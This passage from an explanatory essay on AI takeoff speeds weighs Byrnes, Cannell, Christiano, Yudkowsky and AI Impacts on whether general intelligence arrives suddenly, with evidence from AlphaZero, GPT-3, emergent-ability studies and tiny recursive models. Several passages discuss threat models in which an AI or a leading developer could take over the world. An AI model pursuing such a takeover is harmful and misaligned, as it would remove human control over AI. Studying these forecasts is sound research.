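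All of these calculations depend on a machine being able to learn from about as much computation as a person does, and there is little support for that in existing AI. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. The writer Holden Karnofsky suggested that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. At 300 million, a system that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s would take about 10^30 FLOP to train, some 2,000 times as much as Grok 4. Byrnes can't fully explain the gap, beyond saying that different algorithms are different. His forecast of cheap training therefore depends on the new method resembling the brain in this respect.

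### Memory and bandwidth

A chip also has to store what the system has learned and fetch it quickly, and Cannell thinks the gaming card fails here. He puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, while a high-end data-centre chip in 2023 held about 100 gigabytes, so storage alone would take a hundred chips. Fetching the data is as hard, because such a chip could perform 10^15 operations a second but only about 10^12 memory accesses. If each of the brain's 10^14 operations per second needs its own memory access, one chip would run the mind at a hundredth of human speed.

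The brain's sparse wiring makes the mismatch worse. Each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, whereas AI chips reach their advertised speeds by multiplying full grids of numbers. If a chip represents the brain as such a grid, most of its operations multiply by zero. Cannell therefore equates the brain's 10^14 operations per second with perhaps 10^16 on a chip. Over a lifetime of about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^25 FLOP, the middle of his range.

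Byrnes replies that a computer need not store knowledge the way the brain does. If one fact is used in a thousand calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, while a computer can keep one copy and look it up. He estimated that the whole cortex holds no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He reasoned that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, and that GPT-3, compressed to 100 gigabytes, contains about a hundred times as much of that knowledge as any person has. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second.

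He also disputes that the brain's large storage reduces the amount of calculation it has to do. He estimates that GPT-3 needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process and learn from one word fragment, and that the language areas of the cortex use ten times as much in the third of a second it takes to have a thought. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter gives about 10^12 for GPT-3, which reduces the gap to threefold. Both ratios are loose because they compare processing a word fragment with having a thought.

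In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. The first came after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that this might take 3 gigabytes or substantially more, called his 10-gigabyte limit shaky and said he was more comfortable with 100. The second was that he had confused the information a mind uses with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas in case one of them proves right, so a brain could need far more storage than its useful knowledge takes up.

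Byrnes left his odds unchanged, partly because he had allowed for errors of this size and partly because he expects clever programmers to work around a shortage of memory. He still concedes much of Cannell's point in the second correction. A finished system might be compressed to fit on a gaming card, but one that keeps learning may need the extra capacity, and Byrnes believes real AGI must keep learning.

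### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the 2025 essay in a long comment. He doesn't deny that a much better method may exist, but he expects people to find a poor version of it first and run it on the biggest cluster they can get, perhaps joined to a language model. He argues that somebody will have used a far larger machine to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If so, the world would get a warning, and the firms with data centres would reach superintelligence first.

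Greenblatt also doubts that a simple method is quick to perfect. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in thirty pages, but today's systems took years of research. The new method might start out a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and closing that gap would be slow.

Byrnes agrees that early versions will be bad, but he thinks they will be too bad for anyone to care about. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. He expects the new method to learn more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered board games from scratch by playing against itself. Such a system has to reach human understanding before it can do anything a language model can't, and by then most of the work is done. He estimates that the remaining research will take 0 to 30 person-years, whereas *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who expect language models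 to lead to superintelligence, implies millions.

He also argues that slow progress after that point would require an obstacle that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he expects researchers who grasp the general principle to search them for any tricks they are missing.

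Yudkowsky made a related point in a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He said that there was an almost-working nuclear reactor before the first working one, but only an hour before, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that "flew but 80% slower". In that debate, as in the exchange under Byrnes's essay, both sides agree that predecessors will exist but disagree about whether they will be useful enough to attract money.

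The history of AlphaZero only partly supports Byrnes. Greenblatt points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and that imitating human players had already produced quite strong programs. He estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute. That gap is small for a laboratory that has been experimenting on ten chips and can rent thousands, but one that already fills its largest data centre could need years to close it.

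Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps at once, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts, perhaps twenty, that are each useful alone. Researchers who had found half of them would then have something to sell. A third replied that people copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. This seems right, but it applies best to researchers who copy the brain. Those who find the parts by experiment would keep the ones that help, much as evolution did.

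### Is there a better method to find?

Skeptics often ask why nobody has found such a method, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare. His examples are wheeled suitcases, a redesigned baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat show that people overlook simple ideas, but thousands of well-paid researchers were not looking for those ideas. Chain reactions are a closer comparison, and the delay in that case came from missing physics. Byrnes thinks a missing piece of theory may be holding up AI in the same way.

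Recent work on language models offers some evidence against this view. Most language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Researchers have since built quite different designs, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, and one commenter observed that these match the transformer without substantially beating it. That would make sense if design hardly matters and most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that these designs may share a limit because they all learn by predicting human text, so their similar results are weak evidence about a method that learns in some other way. Byrnes adds that design has mattered before, since transformers improve along a different curve from the networks they replaced.

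Cannell argues more broadly that evolution, over hundreds of millions of years, kept arriving at similar solutions in distant lineages, and that researchers have now rediscovered them as neural networks. He considers a sudden improvement of many orders of magnitude unlikely, partly because chip makers increasingly design their hardware for the current approach. He also treats each further year of smooth progress as evidence against such a jump. Byrnes can accept most of this history, since the cortex is one of evolution's solutions, but he denies that anyone has rediscovered how it learns.

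Several readers objected to calling the algorithm "simple". One found it odd to infer from brains, which look messier than language models, that the core algorithm is simpler than a language model. Another suspected that parts of the algorithm lie outside the genes, in the machinery that builds and maintains cells. Byrnes allows for some fine-tuned complexity, but no more than a small team could work out by trial and error. Neither side can check its claim until someone understands the algorithm.

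Another possibility is that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that people owe their advantage to older regions beneath it. One commenter who had modelled those regions thought so, and expected AGI to be a language model with extra parts. Byrnes doubts it because AI researchers already know about the kinds of learning those regions perform. If the commenter is right, the companies that own the best language models have a head start, and cheap hardware helps outsiders much less.

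If Byrnes is right about the cortex, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method is known. That makes a jump more plausible, since it wouldn't require a giant purchase that others would notice. But the leader's rivals could make the same jump, so the leader could stay ahead only by keeping the method secret or acting before they copied it.

### Companies founded on new methods

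Some well-known researchers have left large labs to look for new methods. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and it had reportedly raised $3 billion by spring 2025. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in 2026 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience, and it also sought about $1 billion. Silver's plan sounds most like the AlphaZero-style learning that Byrnes describes.

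None of them has to believe that the new method will be cheap. Sutskever said in late 2025 that AI was returning to an age of research, but with big computers. A billion dollars would pay for two training runs the size of Grok 4, or for about 100,000 of the runs that Byrnes imagines. Investors may be paying for salaries and many failed experiments, or they may expect a better method to need as many chips as the old one. Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their code, and they could make it without raising any money.

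## View three: spending and progress rise together

People who could profit from a cheap way to build much better AI have a strong incentive to look for it. Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and Katja Grace of AI Impacts therefore expect developers to reach general intelligence through many small improvements, each worth paying for. They think it unlikely that someone will find a huge, cheap improvement that everyone else has missed.

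Hanson argued for gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008, but he expected the first AIs to be computer copies of human brains. As Astral Codex Ten notes, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and Christiano became the main defender of gradual progress in 2018. He left out Hanson's view that intelligence is a messy collection of many parts because he thought it distracted from the stronger economic argument.

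Grace (2018) published her own appeal, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, on the same day as Christiano's essay. She complained that years of debate had changed few minds and hoped a written list of the arguments would help. She suspected she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject did expect a jump.

### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AGI first. He expects even that version to transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one.

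Yudkowsky and Christiano later argued over a passage that makes the same point in terms of investment. Suppose a company can raise $1 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have made a fortune by spending $500 million on an AI that could transform the economy. The same goes for $250 million six months before that. For a single investment to turn ordinary AI into AI that could take over the world, every earlier investor must have passed up the chance to make a fortune. A rival could also have bought a large military advantage earlier and for less money, then used it to seize whatever the leader had.

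This assumes that half the money buys something useful, that investors can tell in advance that it will, and that they are free to sell the result. Yudkowsky disputes all three assumptions.

### A gun worth a hundred times as much

Some technologies become much more useful once they pass a certain point. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. If AI has such a point, steady technical progress could still produce a leap in its economic value. AI Impacts responds to this argument with a hypothetical example about a gun.

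Suppose that today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and that a gun firing at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one firing at just under 500. Other increases in speed help only a little. Suppose also, using invented prices, that today's gun costs $100 and is worth about that much to the buyer, so the faster gun would be worth about $10,000. Manufacturers will try to build it even if each one costs them $9,000, because they can still sell it at a profit. The buyer then gets about a hundred times the usefulness for at least ninety times the price, so usefulness per dollar barely rises even though bullet speed has increased fivefold.

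Buyers would get a much better deal if the fast gun cost $200. But if manufacturing costs fall gradually, they will reach $9,000 before $200, and somebody will start selling the gun then. A cheap leap requires either a sudden fall in cost, perhaps from a new idea, or a threshold that nobody knew about.

If AI follows the same pattern, the first AGI will barely be worth its price. It might be a huge machine that costs almost as much to run as the staff it replaces, and most employers would wait for it to get cheaper.

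AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well history supports it. Its one example is nuclear weapons, which were a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. But a government at war may care more about winning than about value for money. If it can afford the $9,000 guns, its army becomes much stronger at once, even though the guns aren't better value. The example gives good reason to doubt a cheap leap, but less reason to doubt that a rich actor could buy an expensive one.

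### Other routes to a jump

Humans have bigger brains than other apes and accomplish far more. Brain size also appears to correlate with intelligence among people. If size explains the difference, a modest increase in hardware might make an AI far more capable. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. It would be surprising if they had left such a cheap improvement unused.

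AI Impacts also doubts the comparison with apes. Evolution selected for survival and social success, and it isn't clear that humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids at either. Engineers who aimed directly at human-style achievements could probably build a chimp-sized mind that was humanlike but somewhat less capable. The group would reconsider if individual humans turned out to be far better than apes at something evolution plausibly selected for, and if this explained human success better than the sharing of inventions does. It also wants quantitative evidence on how brain size relates to particular skills.

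Yudkowsky, like Byrnes, thinks the apes show that a small change in design can have enormous effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. He accepts that engineers may find general abilities earlier in development than evolution did, but he sees no reason why those early systems should be useful for years before somebody scales one up.

Byrnes's view is closest to what AI Impacts calls the "one algorithm" argument. If intelligence is simple and valuable, researchers might discover it in one or two enormous steps. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps are rare. It would change its mind if intelligence proved unusually simple even for an invention, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps that earlier searches had missed. Byrnes's evidence from the genome bears only on the first condition. His examples of inventions that came late, such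 as the wheeled suitcase, might help with the second, but someone would have to measure how far they departed from earlier trends.

New kinds of technology can also start at a high level. The first aeroplane, for example, had a 40-foot wingspan. AGI might likewise be very powerful from the start. AI Impacts objects that wingspan can start high because nobody cares about it. But people have long wanted to turn resources into profit, so an AGI that suddenly revolutionised the economy would cause a jump in something they already measure, and such jumps are rare. The group asks for a counterexample, historical evidence that important technologies tend to start high, or a reason to expect AGI in particular to do so.

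This reply depends heavily on the historical record. If large jumps in things people care about turned out to be common, most of AI Impacts' counterarguments would be weaker.

Another argument is that an AI that finally matches people at every skill a job needs will already be far better at some of them, so replacing the worker could bring a sudden gain. The group replies that people can usually use the machine's strengths before then, as drivers do with computer navigation. But it admits that a jump could still happen where the last missing skill keeps the others from being used. For example, a computer that thinks quickly but can't drive safely can't make a human driver think faster.

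### What if nobody believes in it?

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky typed out his objections to Christiano's essay as he read it, and the two argued that night. Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI (2021), published the transcript that November.

Yudkowsky's central objection borrows an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who holds that the world is still full of secrets, meaning things that people could find out but few know or believe. As Yudkowsky reads it, Christiano's view implies that no such secrets remain on the path to AGI. On that view, nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, because everyone would know which approach was right and already be paying for it. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is not so well run. If it were, he argues, somebody would have foreseen the profits in a pandemic, and mRNA vaccine factories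 would have been ready when Covid-19 appeared.

He also doubts that a nearly finished technology has nearly the same effect as a finished one. He knew of no company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and reached a tenth of its market value, and no cryptocurrency that did a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. A weaker AI may exist without producing a result exciting enough to persuade a board to spend $100 million.

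Regulation could also remove the early profits. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour earns its owner little extra. Christiano answered that AI could still do plenty of useful work on factories, solar panels, robots and data centres, and that at least one country would probably allow them to be built. In his view, if an AI could suddenly end the world, other AI products should be appearing just as suddenly and earning $100 billion a year.

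Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most concretely about AlphaGo. Yudkowsky observed that companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built it, but no other team of that size was building anything like it. Six days later, Christiano replied that the money spent on software in general doesn't predict whether anyone can make progress at Go. He thinks DeepMind advanced so quickly because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and that the jump was still worth only a few years of progress.

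Christiano does not expect AGI to be neglected in that way. He put AI research spending in 2021 at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach something like trillions before AI transformed the world. A newcomer would then be competing with an industry that had already tried most of the easy improvements. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began to.

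Yudkowsky also conceded that he could imagine AGI first coming from the most popular research, where dozens of competitors make many small improvements. But he would not accept this as the default, and he noted that one firm can pull ahead even in such an industry, as the chip maker TSMC had done. Nvidia has a similar lead. Christiano estimated that it was selling its chips at ten times their cost and guessed that rivals would erode that lead. Analysts still measure the world's AI hardware in units of Nvidia chips, so the lead has at least been slow to disappear.

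### The test that scaling provided

Yudkowsky's objection fits the period before 2020 well, when Google could easily have outspent OpenAI on scaling and did not. AI Impacts says it last revised its list of arguments on 26 May 2020, within days of the GPT-3 announcement. The list treats unused gains from hardware as surprising, yet the largest technology companies were leaving such gains unused.

Christiano's view fits the following years better. The sudden hundredfold purchase that Jones expected never came. Developers built weaker models in between, and people learned from them. The economic argument only requires investors to notice an opportunity before the last step, not immediately, and they noticed scaling in time.

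That was partly luck. If a hundred times GPT-3's compute had been enough for AGI, one convinced billionaire could have paid for it in 2021, while most of the industry was still hesitating. The industry's delay did not undermine Christiano's view, because the gain it left unused turned out to be much smaller than AGI.

Coding assistants offer another test of this view. Christiano said in the exchange that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, was still not useful, and he predicted crappy coding assistants followed by slightly less crappy ones. The Claude Code creator's report of December 2025, even taken at face value, came more than four years later, after many weaker assistants. Yudkowsky had expected jumps in ability but would not commit to a forecast. He said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap in two years would surprise him very much.

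The economic argument is weaker if general intelligence comes from a new method. If the decisive experiment is as cheap as Byrnes expects, investors won't have a chance to fund a worse version first. Big rewards do attract people to the search, and the billion-dollar start-ups looking for new methods show that investors will fund unfashionable ideas. But a half-finished discovery may be useless however much money is spent on it. For this case, Christiano has to rely on his claim that most past progress in AI did not depend on a few key insights.

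One reader of his essay suggested how that claim could be wrong. Sometimes a new algorithm slows the growth in computation as a problem gets larger, so that an impractical problem becomes easy. Christiano knew of no case with much economic impact. He said his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common, and at least a bit if there had ever been one. The reader's only example was an unpublished result from a small field.

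### Fast progress without a jump

In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel distinguishes the claim that AGI might emerge suddenly from the claim that its abilities might explode after it emerges. People often make the two claims together, but Garfinkel explains that neither implies the other. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a jump to AGI and the second as a jump from it, and warns that people who say "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean.

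The economic argument is about the jump to AGI and gives little reason to expect a calm aftermath. Christiano does not expect one. He says in his essay that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence. Even in the takeoff he calls "slow", world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas Christiano put actual growth at 3% to 4%, which doubles output in about twenty years.

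Under this definition, an early AGI could also make his forecast wrong. If the first one-year doubling began in 2030, the preceding four-year doubling would have to begin in 2026. He told Yudkowsky that if the world were transformed as early as 2025, some of his assumptions must have been wrong.

World output may be a poor test, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually yet hardly affect the economy until it was close to transforming it. Suppose AI produces 2% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while all other output stays constant. Total output rises by 18% in the first year and then multiplies by two and a half in the second. Christiano's four-year doubling never happens, even though AI's growth rate stays the same.

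Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out. At 1.001 times, it grows about 22,000-fold in ten thousand generations. A tiny improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself could make a similar difference. Christiano replies that people are already improving AI, so progress won't have to wait until an AI can sustain it alone. He expects AI to help researchers a little at first, then double their output, and overtake them when its contribution is about as large as theirs. He guessed that AI systems would then take about a year to double their impact, whereas Yudkowsky's picture suggested weeks or less.

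Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that later AIs could do most of the research, so the final stages would take much less time than the early ones. In an example Christiano gave, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings happen within two years of the start.

A lead can become much more valuable during such a period, even without a sudden jump in progress. Suppose two companies follow that schedule, one six months behind the other. After a year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. After 21 months it is 2.8 times as capable, and six weeks later 4.8 times. Christiano also expects a few firms to become enormous. He put Google at about 1% of the US economy in 2021 and imagined it and its peers might reach 10% to 20%. Grace likewise thinks somebody could take over the world without a step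 change in anything, although she considers it less likely than a takeover that follows one.

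## Does more hardware make a narrow system general?

More chips will probably make a Go program better at Go, but to become generally intelligent, it would have to improve at everything else too. Developers have enlarged several very different systems over the past decade, and what each could do afterwards depended mostly on what it had been trained on.

### From one board game to three

DeepMind built AlphaGo to play only Go and trained it partly on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then presented AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours.

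AlphaZero's network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result. A search then plays out many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. Because the search looks ahead, it tends to choose better moves than the network alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the game's result, and the improved network then guides the next search. Training reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a penalty on large parameters, where z is the result, v is the network's forecast, and π and p are the move probabilities from the search and the network.

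To train AlphaZero on each of chess, shogi and Go, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to generate practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network on nearly 2.9 billion positions. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played 100-game matches in all three games. It won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It beat the shogi program Elmo 90 to 8, with two draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero 60 to 40.

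*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. But only the method was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that mastered chess had no training in shogi.

DeepMind extended the method from one game to three by removing parts that suited only Go, not by adding hardware. For example, AlphaGo Zero treated a rotated board as the same position, which works in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in one direction. AlphaGo Zero still played only Go, even though DeepMind eventually trained it for a hundred times as long as AlphaZero.

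AlphaZero also needs exact rules so that it can look ahead, a clear result at the end, and the freedom to lose millions of games without consequences, none of which chips can supply. A company gets one attempt at launching a product and, if it fails, may argue for years about why. With a thousand times as many chips, AlphaZero could play far more chess, but the games would contain no information about running a company. AlphaGo therefore lacked more than size, contrary to the forum story in which bigger networks turn it into a superintelligence.

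### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI did get much broader ability by enlarging a system. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had about 117 times as many parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the two designs as the same except for their attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the network can draw on at each point. Hardware was the largest change, but OpenAI also used more varied text. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), GPT-3 learned from web pages, Wikipedia and books, while GPT-2 learned only from web pages.

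The researchers tested GPT-3 in three ways, without adjusting its parameters for the task. In "zero-shot" tests, the model received only an instruction. In "one-shot" tests it also saw one worked example, and in "few-shot" tests it usually saw between 10 and 100. For example, a user could type several English words with their French translations, then another English word, and the model would continue the list. Across 42 benchmarks, results without examples improved steadily with model size, and results with examples improved faster. So larger models contained more knowledge and were also better at picking up a task from the prompt.

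Training on text can teach a model to learn from examples because text contains so many different tasks. A web page may hold a recipe, a contract, a proof or a computer program, and a model that predicts all of them well has to learn something about each. Many documents also set up a pattern and then continue it, as a vocabulary list or a set of solved exercises does. A model that works out the pattern from the first few entries makes fewer errors on the rest. Training on text therefore rewards the ability to learn from examples in a way that training on a billion Go positions does not, even though nobody chose that ability as a goal.

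Part of the mechanism is known. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 transformer models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly formed "induction heads" after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. These parts of the network find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The models became able to use examples at the same time. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so if it followed the same course, it passed this point in the first 2% of its training.

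GPT-2 could already attempt many tasks without retraining, but it did most of them badly. OpenAI's extra hardware made this broad system good enough to be useful; it did not turn a narrow system into a general one. The breadth came from the training text, and the larger model could learn more of that text. GPT-3 looked to some people like evidence that scale creates generality, perhaps because predicting the next word sounds like a single narrow task.

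### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Even if a system is already broad, more hardware might make it better in sudden jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a typical test of such an ability, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, then do much better. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, so a company that bought a hundred times more compute might get abilities that neither it nor its rivals expected.

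In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. If a model adds two long numbers and gets one digit wrong, a test that requires an exact match gives it no credit. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, addition scores rose steadily with model size, Quanta Magazine reports. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence that the whole was "greater than the sum of its parts".

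Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

| Accuracy per step | 20-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

The improvement from 12% to 82% matters to anyone who needs the task done. An employer can't use an assistant that ruins seven jobs out of eight, and may well pay for one that completes four out of five. But someone who had measured the accuracy of each step could have predicted the change. The table also shows that the model doesn't become useful all at once. When it can manage most 20-step jobs, it still fails most 200-step jobs, and it needs another tenfold cut in errors to reach the same success rate on those. Real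 work won't match these figures exactly, because good workers notice their mistakes and confused ones make several in a row.

Some jumps in performance remain even when researchers change the scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random starting points at each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two distinct groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden leap, at a size that depended partly on luck.

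The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring can't be the whole explanation. They found a similar split in language models. They took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its top layer 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture containing 10% multiple-choice exam questions. Some copies scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Every copy of a model three times larger scored around 25% or better. Much of the jump came from learning to answer in the required format, which is a modest ability.

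In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a language model when it gains an ability. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size and copies saved throughout training. One test required models to continue a repeated string of characters. A model's probability of answering correctly stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned it sooner on average.

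The leap coincided with a change in which earlier characters the model attended to. When the researchers put the later attention patterns into the copy of the model saved just before the leap, that copy recovered most of the missing performance. In a separate artificial task, they gave a network the correct pattern from the start, and it learned the task almost at once. Scale made a model more likely to find the pattern, but a researcher who knew the pattern could supply it without extra hardware.

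So some abilities do arrive abruptly, as Wei and colleagues claimed, though others only seem to, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also finds that finer measures smooth out some jumps but not others. However, the experiments that show real jumps involve small models and small skills, such as copying a string. If a large model gains thousands of these skills at different times, its overall ability can still rise smoothly.

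A sudden leap to general intelligence would require many abilities to appear together, or one that improves nearly everything else. Learning from examples is the best known candidate for such an ability, and it does appear abruptly. But it appears early in training, even in very small models, so developers had it long before anyone could afford a model on GPT-3's scale. Another such ability might appear at a scale nobody has tried, but the evidence gives no particular reason to expect one, and Zhao's results suggest that a few smaller models might show it first by chance.

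### A tiny model that got worse when enlarged

The Tiny Recursive Model contrasts with GPT-3 because it did well on a test of reasoning with only about 7 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025, *Less is More*) built it to solve puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize foundation. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People find most of these puzzles easy.

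The model stores a proposed answer and a set of working notes as numbers. A two-layer network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and then repeats the process. Reusing the same two layers lets the model do the work of a much deeper network while using far fewer parameters.

The training material was narrow, consisting of ARC puzzles, 160 tasks from a closely related collection called ConceptARC, and a thousand altered versions of each example with the colours swapped or the grids turned and shifted. Training took about three days on four H100s, which would cost roughly $340 to $510 at the rental prices used earlier. The model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In the same comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%, and DeepSeek R1, with nearly 100,000 times as many parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%. Grok 4 scored higher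 than all three, at 66.7% and 16.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that the work won first place among the papers in ARC Prize's 2025 competition.

Enlarging this cheap model made it worse, contrary to the scenario in which someone adds hardware to a small system and gets general intelligence. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the layers from two to four and reduced the repetitions to keep computation about the same, accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. More repetition helped only up to a point. Increasing the effective depth from 20 layers to 42 raised Sudoku accuracy from 81.9% to 87.4%, but at 72 layers it fell to 84.2%.

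The likely cause is a shortage of data. With only a thousand different Sudoku puzzles to learn from, a larger network can memorise peculiarities of the examples and then do worse on new ones. GPT-3 had hundreds of billions of words to learn from, so extra parameters were useful. More chips alone would not have fixed the puzzle solver's problem, but a much larger and more varied collection of puzzles might have.

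The model's skill was also tied closely to the particular puzzles. It receives a learned label that identifies each puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public version that scored 40% with the correct labels and zero on the same grids with blank or random labels. They suggest that the label retrieves a stored procedure for that puzzle, but they did not examine the network's internals to confirm this. They also found that much of the score came from voting over a thousand altered versions of each puzzle. With one attempt and no vote, the model scored 29.25%.

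Even among puzzles, doing well on one kind did not guarantee doing well on another. The variant that was best at Sudoku scored 0% on mazes, and the variant that scored 85.3% on mazes scored 74.7% on Sudoku. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate copy for each kind of puzzle, as DeepMind had done for its board games.

Other researchers have since tried the design on new tasks, training it from scratch each time. Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026), in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, tested a version with 28 million parameters on writing short Python programs. It did better than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters but worse than a larger one with the same effective depth. Each training step took about 175 times as much compute as the smaller transformer's. Rauba and Fanconi (2026), in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, used simple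 tasks with strings of characters and found no reliable gain from the full design when all the models used the same amount of compute.

This may be because repetition helps with reasoning more than with knowledge. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a finding that models which reuse their layers match ordinary ones on reasoning tasks but do much worse at memorisation. A system can solve puzzles with little knowledge, but it needs more to write a contract or run a factory. The finding is weak evidence against Byrnes's hope that a simple design on cheap chips could become generally intelligent, because his method would learn continually from the world and the one that relies on repetition doesn't.

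### Letting a finished model think for longer

Hardware can also help after training by giving a finished model more computing time on each problem. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. But the extra time on chess positions improved only its chess.

Language models gained much more from run-time compute once developers had trained them to reason. OpenAI's o3 writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version took the ARC-AGI-1 test on two compute budgets in December 2024. With six attempts at each puzzle, it scored 75.7% for about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5% for about $4,560 a puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person to solve one.

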